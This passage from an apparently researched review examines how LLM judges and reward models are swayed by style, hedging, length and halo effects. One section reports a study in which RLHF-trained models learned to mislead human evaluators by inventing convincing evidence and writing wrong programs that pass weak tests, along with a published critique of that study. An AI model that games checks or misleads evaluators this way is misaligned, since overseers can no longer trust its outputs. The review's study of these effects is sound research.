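Most of these tests check whether a verdict stays the same when it should. A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass them, so Chen and colleagues measured both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that changes the correct one.

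The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For example, if the evidence supports the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim broader, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes it more certain. Three people labelled the edits, and the test included only those that most of them agreed had the intended effect.

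Across seven judges, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges rarely reacted to changes in format, tone or word order, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561. These were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. The high invariance is partly a product of the method, because the researchers asked for graded scores and then chose cut-offs that kept each judge's invariance at 0.90 or above. The results don't cover verbosity bias, because the researchers had to drop the edits that added length when annotators disagreed too often about whether those edits changed the meaning.

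The judges detected broader claims more often than more certain ones, with sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. The difference was in the same direction for all seven judges, and its interval is 0.05 to 0.19. Removing a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time, the least of any edit. A halo effect could contribute to this if a more confident tone makes a claim seem better supported, but a judge that fails to detect small changes in certainty would produce the same result without one.

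This result can be consistent with EMBER, in which hedges had too much influence, because the two tests used different criteria. A judge of correctness should ignore "I'm not sure", since it doesn't change whether 53 is the first prime number above 50. But when the criterion is overclaiming, the judge should react to a word like "may", which affects whether a claim fits uncertain evidence. The tests also used different judges, but together their results suggest that it would be wrong to make judges ignore hedges altogether.

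### Halo between criteria

The tests so far examine how style affects a verdict. Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading instead tests whether a judge's score on one criterion is tied to its scores on others. Sunkavalli preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The measure of halo is the correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria. A statistical model predicts each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, and the residual is the actual score minus the prediction. For example, if the model predicts 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are +40. If a judge's residuals tend to rise and fall together across essays, the cause may be a halo effect or a real link between two skills that the model doesn't account for.

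In the preregistered comparison, 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, and their residuals had an average correlation of 0.264. Scores from individual human raters were not available for those essays, so Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained raters of English essays, whose pooled correlation was 0.148. The gap was just over the preregistered margin of 0.10, which suggested that the judges had more halo than people. But the essays, language and criteria also differed, and any of these differences could have caused the gap.

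Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted a single model to all the scores in each set. This reversed the result. The judges' median was lower than both human raters' figures in each set, at 0.19 compared with 0.36 and 0.47 in one, and 0.37 compared with 0.53 and 0.59 in the other. This matched check supersedes the first comparison, although Sunkavalli ran it only after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved.

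The matched figures may exaggerate the halo in the human scores. The same human raters had figures between 0 and 0.26 when the statistical model contained only human scores. When it contains scores from 11 language models and two people, its estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the language models. If a human rater thinks an essay is better than the language models' scores suggest, all of that rater's sub-scores will tend to exceed the predictions. This would look like halo even if the rater had assessed each criterion carefully. The evidence therefore does not show whether people or language models have more halo.

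Sunkavalli also tested a remedy in another analysis that was not preregistered. Six of the cheaper judges scored the same essays twice, once with all five criteria in a single call and once with a separate call for each criterion. With separate calls, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease. This fits Ito and Kashima's result for crowdworkers and supports scoring each rubric item in a separate request.

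Part of the fall in correlation between criteria may come from chance variation. The judges' scores varied somewhat from call to call, and scoring each criterion in a separate call makes that variation independent across criteria, which lowers the correlation. A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee more accurate sub-scores, since a judge that scored every criterion at random would show no halo effect.

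## Effects on reward models, training and leaderboards

### Hedges from preference data to trained models

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a penalty on hedging in preference data, in a reward model and in finished models, all from 2023 or earlier.

In four public preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The researchers had expected strengtheners to be more common in the chosen texts, but they were also slightly more common in the rejected ones (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters seemed to dislike hedges without rewarding added certainty.

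These small differences don't show that the hedge itself lost a text votes. Writers hedge when they are unsure, so the hedged texts may have been wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with a strengthener were right, compared with 32% of those with a hedge.

The researchers then tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, with openings such as "I think it's" as the responses. Plain openings averaged a score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula given earlier, a 5.9-point lead means plain wording would win more than 99% of comparisons with hedged wording. In the datasets, raters chose hedged texts only about 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters'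 preference, or it may have given odd scores because the openings were unlike the full answers it was trained on.

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF, mostly with prompts that asked the model to state its certainty. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF models did the reverse. This can happen even if strengtheners score no higher than plain answers, because a model that has to state its certainty can't give a plain answer, and the reward model scored strengtheners 2.7 points above hedges. When prompts didn't ask for certainty, the nine public models used hedges or strengtheners in only about 5% of answers, which also fits the reward model's ranking.

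The evidence is consistent at each stage but comes from different systems. OpenAssistant's reward model was not used to train GPT-3 or Llama 2, and Llama 2's chat versions had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. The comparison of Llama 2 with Command has a similar weakness. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, on preference data that differed only in how raters treated hedges.

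Zhou and colleagues also tested how users respond to misplaced confidence. In a trivia game, players saw questions about little-known capitals and an AI's answers. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. In one version, with 25 players, five of the AI's first 20 answers were wrong but confident. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time.

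That figure shows the harm a misleading tone can do, but it isn't evidence of a halo effect. The players had almost no other information, and 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right. Relying on a confident answer therefore earned 0.32 points on average, more than looking the answer up. More worryingly, the harm lasted. In the next 30 rounds the AI's tone matched its accuracy, yet these players made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players who had started with an underconfident AI.

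A separate group relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones. Training that removes hedges could therefore make users trust wrong answers more, even if it adds no strengtheners.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a public leaderboard of reward models. They argued that a reward model capable of judging a task should rank answers in this order, where r is the reward:

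r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

The hedged versions began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the direct versions began with "The answer is". All five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although the proposed order puts the hedged ones higher. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

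This is better evidence that wording has an effect than the preference datasets provide, because the answer itself stayed the same. But a reward is an overall score, so it can't show whether the hedge made an answer seem less accurate or only less desirable.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems, each with a wrong solution, a concise correct one and a correct one nearly three times as long, at about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether it is concise or long. The OpenAssistant model did much better when the correct solution was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the models seem to have overcorrected, since it is reasonable to avoid padding but not to favour a wrong solution as a result.

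Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model. For each answer, the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and derives the score from them. Call this list h. The researchers collect h for many hedged answers and for the same answers in direct form. They average each set, subtract the direct average from the hedged one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates hedged from direct wording. For any new answer, they replace h with

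h_new = h − α(p · h)p

and let the model compute the score from h_new. The product p · h measures how far the answer's activations lie along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1 all of it goes.

Suppose a reward model's activations were only two numbers, one for hedging and one for correctness, and its score was correctness minus hedging. A correct but hedged answer with correctness 3 and hedging 2 would score 1. A wrong but direct answer with correctness 2 and hedging 0 would score 2, so it would rank higher. Setting the hedging number to zero changes the scores to 3 and 2, which puts the correct answer first. Real activations don't separate the two qualities this cleanly, and removing the hedging direction may also remove useful information.

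The correction reduced the penalty on hedges in all five models. They still scored direct wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they could not. The same method narrowed the gaps due to length. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% before and after the hedging correction, and 69.3% after the length correction.

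A further test showed that removing too much can do harm. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct and incorrect answers and measured how well the preferred label tracked correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the model that had started out best. Half-strength removal left that second model's correlation almost unchanged. Confidence had carried some information about correctness in that model. As with Soumik's prompts for LLM judges, one setting did not suit every model.

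The method also failed to fix sycophancy. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer, the models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The researchers also had no fix for the reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models.

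Fein and colleagues did not use the corrected rewards in RLHF, so it is unclear how much these corrections would change a trained model. They did use these rewards to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths problem. The length correction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models against imperfect rewards and had people check the results. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.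 Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. The general one was trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

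| Reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. After task-specific training, evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

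The study is mainly evidence that training can teach models to exploit weak checking, and a confident tone is only one way to do that. A halo effect is not the most likely explanation for much of what it found. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. An invented statistic misleads people through its content, whatever its tone. In the programming task, the reward ignored style, and the wrong programs became harder to read rather than more polished. They fooled evaluators by passing the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

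There is also a dispute about how realistic the training was. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported problems in the original code. In the reading task, the model received only the start of each passage, which lacked necessary information in about 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument that sounded good but could reward correctness only by luck.

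Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text explains much of the difference in accuracy, but it does not by itself explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings.

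In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers argued that a reward model without the passage is a fair stand-in for people short of time, who can't check a long passage either. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of what happens when raters cannot check, but a weaker defence of the claim that standard RLHF has this effect. The programming result is better supported. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there.

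### Style scores on a leaderboard

Developers commonly measure progress by how often a judge prefers their model's answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for a preference on each of five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between models' overall scores and their style scores was 0.999. It was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

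The first figure suggests that style decides the ranking, but doesn't prove it. The judge gave the style and overall verdicts together, so it may have rated an answer's style higher because it liked the answer as a whole. That would be a halo effect in the opposite direction. Models that write well may also be better in other ways that the judge values.

The correlation also compares models' total wins, which can match even when the style and overall verdicts on individual answers differ. For example, a model could win 60 of 100 comparisons on style and 60 overall, but win as few as 20 on both. If a weaker model won 40 on each measure and a stronger one won 80 on each, the correlation across the three models would be perfect, even if the two verdicts often differed.

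Feuer and colleagues got better evidence by editing the answers of the top-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's overall score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The edits differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and compression may remove useful explanation. Still, a loss of only 13% when every answer contains a new error suggests the judge missed many of the errors or gave them little weight.

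The researchers also measured three models before and after DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. Unlike comparisons between different developers' models, this keeps the starting model fixed. All three models scored higher on Arena-Hard-Auto after DPO and lower on tests of world knowledge. The model with the largest gain rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. It also became safer and slightly better at following instructions, so the comparison does not show that style produced the gain.

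### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a way to separate the effect of style from these rankings. Their model of a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

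Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how strongly one of these features is associated with winning. The regression estimates every β and γ together from the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β. Without the γ terms, this is the formula given earlier for reward models.

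The regression divides each difference by the total. For length, z is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), so an answer three times as long as the other has a z of 0.5. If γ for length were 1 and the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would win 62% of the time. The regression would attribute the extra wins to length rather than to the model.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the votes come from ordinary use, not from an experiment that varied only style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better, for example because they show the reasoning. In that case, the control underrates models that give longer, better answers.

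The Llama 4 episode in April 2025 showed how a developer could tailor a model to leaderboard votes. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for human preference, on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, arranged to add the publicly released version to the leaderboard, and changed its policies.

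Later that month, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the features it controlled for. A language model classified the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 model and Grok-3 dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose. These data are observational too, so the cheerful answers may also have been better in other respects.

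This scale measures warmth, not assertiveness, so "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" and "I think the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" would probably both count as neutral. A style control adjusts only for the features it measures. If voters penalise hedges, the penalty stays in the model's strength β, except for any part that correlates with length, formatting or warmth. A control for assertiveness would need to count hedges and strengtheners, and ideally also check whether they matched the accuracy of the answers.

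Arena has continued to use style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports style-controlled scores, and Arena updated its public dataset of rankings after the user andreferretti pointed out a missing model in *Text style control is out of sync*. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. This prevents developers from earning a rank with a version nobody else can use, but they can still tune a public model to win votes.

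The votes now also affect rankings indirectly. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models based on millions of user preferences. Any penalty on hedges in the votes could carry over to these rankings. Checking this would require a separate test with hedged and direct versions of the same answer.
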